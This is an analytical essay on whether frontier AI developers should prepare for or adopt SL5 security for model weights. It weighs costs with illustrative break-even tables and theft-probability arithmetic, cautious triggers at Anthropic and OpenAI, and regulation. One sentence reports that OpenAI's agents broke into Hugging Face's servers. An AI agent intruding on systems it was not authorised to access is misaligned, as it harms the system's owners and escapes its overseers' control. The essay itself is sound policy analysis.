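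There is no well-established public figure for what SL5 would cost. Construction costs are probably easier to estimate than how much SL5 would slow research, on which RAND's experts disagreed widely. For example, they disagreed on whether a developer has to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens.

### Waiting, preparing or adopting now

The Task Force wants developers to do the slow work early, so that they could have SL5 in place within six months of deciding to adopt it. It doesn't ask them to run SL5 today. A developer can therefore wait, prepare, or adopt SL5 as soon as possible.

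Let $q$ be the chance that it will build a model dangerous enough to need SL5, and $x$ the average monthly loss from holding that model without SL5. Preparing costs $P$. Running SL5 before it is needed costs a further $B$, including the slower research. Suppose that an unprepared developer would need 30 months to reach SL5, and that the dangerous model arrives after the preparations are complete. The expected losses are

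$$\text{wait: } q(P+30x),\qquad \text{prepare: } P+6qx,\qquad \text{adopt now: } P+B .$$

Preparing is better than waiting if $24qx>(1-q)P$, and adopting now is better than preparing if $6qx>B$. With invented figures of \$300 million for $P$ and \$600 million for $B$, the break-even probabilities are:

| Monthly loss without SL5 | Prepare instead of waiting if $q$ is above | Adopt now instead of preparing if $q$ is above |
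|---|---|---|
| \$100 million | 11% | Never |
| \$1 billion | 1.2% | 10% |
| \$10 billion | 0.12% | 1% |

So preparing is much easier to justify than adopting now. If the monthly loss is \$1 billion, someone who puts the chance between 2% and 9% should prepare but not adopt now.

Maximin in effect sets $q$ to 1, and so favours adopting now if the monthly loss is above \$100 million. Minimax regret favours it only if the monthly loss is above \$250 million. But a developer that is equally pessimistic about the burden might put $B$ at \$60 billion, and then maximin favours preparing unless the monthly loss is above \$10 billion. As in the museum's payoff table, pessimism about both unknowns can favour the middle option.

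A developer can also limit $x$ by halting training. If it finds that its next model will need SL5, it can stop for six months while it switches the protection on. The monthly loss is then whatever the halt costs, which may be a lot of money but isn't a catastrophe. This only works if the developer recognises the danger before the model exists and really would stop.

### How much a thief would gain

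The size of $x$ depends partly on how long the thief would otherwise have to wait for a comparable model. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. Most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so anyone can download them. If this continues, a thief who steals an American model today gains roughly half a year.

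A stolen copy can't be recovered, but the advantage it gives fades. For a model that writes better software, half a year of advantage is probably a commercial loss rather than a disaster. But Thiergart and colleagues consider a developer close to fully automating AI research. A state that stole such a model could use it to build better ones, so its advantage might grow. The average gap on tests is also a poor predictor of when public models will gain a particular dangerous ability, which might come much later than other abilities.

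Rivals can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms are helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models. Outsiders can't check all the evidence, since part of the report is classified. If the committee is right, a developer that secures its weights but sells access to the model has protected only part of what rivals want. SL5 is therefore worth more for a model the developer keeps to itself.

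Research ideas can leak too, and they take up much less data than the weights. RAND has defined a separate set of five levels for protecting research ideas, and leaves each organisation to decide which ones are worth the expense.

### "Cannot rule it out"

Preparing early helps only if a developer can tell when to switch on SL5. Developers have already had to make decisions like this without knowing how dangerous a model was.

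Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its first policy in 2023 on if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, stricter safeguards had to follow. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, which protects against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. The company could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, though it hadn't established that it was. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started work on them when its latest model didn't yet require them, because it thought future models might.

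This decision assumed the worst about the model but not about who might try to steal it. Anthropic's change log (2026) shows that in the same month the company narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Someone following the maximum-security rule would have assumed that such people were already on the staff.

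OpenAI has made similar decisions. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology and added the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. On 7 August 2026, as Reuters reported, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model would reach "Critical", the level above High, in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. On 1 September it classed the model as Critical, and two days later it began releasing it to selected customers, but limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

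Both companies assumed their models were more dangerous than they had proved, then applied the safeguards for that level of danger. This is graded protection with a cautious threshold for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's pause in August came closest to the maximum-security rule, but keeping Astra unreleased would have been the strongest protection.

The combination makes sense because almost nobody can rule out a danger completely. Requiring the most expensive response in every such case would be ruinous, but requiring only the next level up is affordable. The weakness is that the company chooses both the trigger and the response, and it can change either when it becomes inconvenient.

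Judging whether the trigger has been met is also getting harder. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming difficult to rule out confidently and took more subjective judgment than it liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report was a reasonable response to the doubt, but it doesn't improve the security of the weights.

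### What SL5 would take from other people

SL5 could slow AI safety research. Some safety researchers study what happens inside a model, which requires direct access to the weights. Under the draft standard, they would need to work in an enclave, where staff would have to test and sign each program before the researchers could run it. But AI models could run research experiments outside the enclaves, in confined environments with lighter checks on new code. Unless the developer is careful, these rules could delay the people who examine its models more than the models themselves. RAND thinks well-designed tools that let people work with the weights without being able to copy them can considerably reduce this kind of conflict between security and research.

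Staff would lose some privacy. They can know the terms in advance and work somewhere else, unlike the students whose records the German police searched, but they have less choice if every leading developer adopts the same rules.

Power is a harder problem. RAND expects that fully achieving SL5 will require help from the national security community. A government that vets the staff and helps guard the buildings gains influence over a technology that outsiders can hardly examine. Preventing theft also doesn't stop the people in charge from misusing a model. The draft standard requires two people to authorise critical operations, which helps a little. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, recommends that once AI can automate research, controls should be strong enough to restrain even a company's chief executive.

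Openness also has practical value for security. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They argued that such models help defenders find and fix weaknesses. In an example from CBS News, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used open-weight models to investigate a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents, because safeguards on leading closed models had mistaken its work for an attack.

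If one developer adopts SL5, others can still publish their weights. A law requiring SL5 for every capable model would prevent that, because published weights can't be kept secret. A developer that publishes a model's weights also can't recall them. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports security researchers' point that the original developer can't control every copy or later change. The decision to publish therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as the decision to spend less on security.

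### Should a careful developer go first?

Anthropic's 2026 policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect models that could automate AI research with security roughly in line with SL4. Its own plan includes ambitious research projects, launched by April, on security against the best-resourced attackers, but the company does not promise to reach that level alone.

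Anthropic argues that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused to add safeguards while the others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the revised policy as leaving almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, since the company promises only to make a good argument and decides for itself what counts as one.

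Anthropic's reasoning is stronger for theft than it first appears, because a thief can choose the victim. Suppose a state tries to steal equally good models from three developers. Each attempt is independent, with a 50% chance of success against a developer at SL3 and a 10% chance against one at SL5.

| Developers at SL5 | Chance that the state gets at least one model |
|---|---|
| None | 87.5% |
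| One | 77.5% |
| Two | 59.5% |
| All three | 27.1% |

The first developer to adopt SL5 reduces the danger by 10 percentage points and the last reduces it by 32, so each has more reason to adopt it once the others have. A promise to match one's rivals is therefore much better than no promise, and Anthropic's policy includes commitments that apply when it can be confident that relevant competitors are doing the same. But if all three developers promise only to follow, none will adopt SL5.

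If one developer is well ahead, a state that wants the best model can steal it only from that company, so SL5 there cuts the chance of theft from 50% to 10% even if rivals don't adopt it. The leader therefore has less justification for waiting than its rivals do, although it also has more to lose if SL5 slows it down.

The argument from competition also applies only to measures that slow a developer down. Designing a building to the right specification, or asking a chip manufacturer for a security feature, costs money but needn't delay research. A developer can do both even if its rivals don't. The same is true of most of SL3, which protects against criminals and disgruntled employees whatever rivals do.

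David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that every month counts because the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China. 80,000 Hours replies that China couldn't keep up without American chips, so American policy partly determines how quickly rivals catch up and how much time a cautious developer has.

Governments could remove much of the disadvantage of going first by requiring the same protection from everyone. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must treat the security of leading AI companies as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report that defined SL5, proposes a national effort to reach it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal,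 would instead have government agencies set hazard levels and matching safeguards, as they do for nuclear facilities and pathogens, and send in independent examiners.

So far, the American government has mostly offered guidance. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* describes a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that is voluntary for private companies, though it could later appear in government contracts.

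Requirements also need to be worth having if the danger turns out to be small. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, accepts only measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even in that case, and that don't systematically disadvantage more cautious developers. Preparing for SL5 could pass this test if governments shared the cost, but requiring every developer to meet SL5 now would probably fail.

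### When to switch SL5 on

Rawls's conditions support the same conclusion. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a top state is to steal model weights, and the theft of a model that could automate AI research might be unacceptable. But a developer that runs SL5 now may give up safety research and a lead over less careful rivals, both of which it has good reason to care about. If it only prepares for SL5, it gives up little besides money. It should therefore bring its security up to SL3 without delay, start the slow work for SL5, and put SL5 into operation before it trains a model that could do most AI research without people.

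That last step needs a date or a measurement. If abilities double every $d$ months and SL5 takes $m$ months to switch on, the developer has to start when its models reach a fraction

$$2^{-m/d}$$

of the dangerous level. Fist and colleagues put the doubling time at seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity. A developer that has prepared, and so needs six months, should start at about 55% of the dangerous level in software or 44% in cybersecurity. One that needs 30 months would have to start at about 5% or 2%, when few people would believe the danger was coming.

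These percentages look more exact than they are, because nobody knows which level is dangerous. A cautious trigger like Anthropic's or OpenAI's is most useful under this kind of uncertainty. A developer could start the six months when it can no longer rule out that its next model will cross the threshold. Outside examiners should check that judgment, since the company will want to keep working.

The developer should also write down when the weights can leave SL5. One obvious time is when anyone can download a model with the same dangerous abilities, because keeping the old weights secret then protects very little. At the current gap, this might happen six or seven months after the model first appears. The developer would still have to stop intruders from tampering with any copy it was using.
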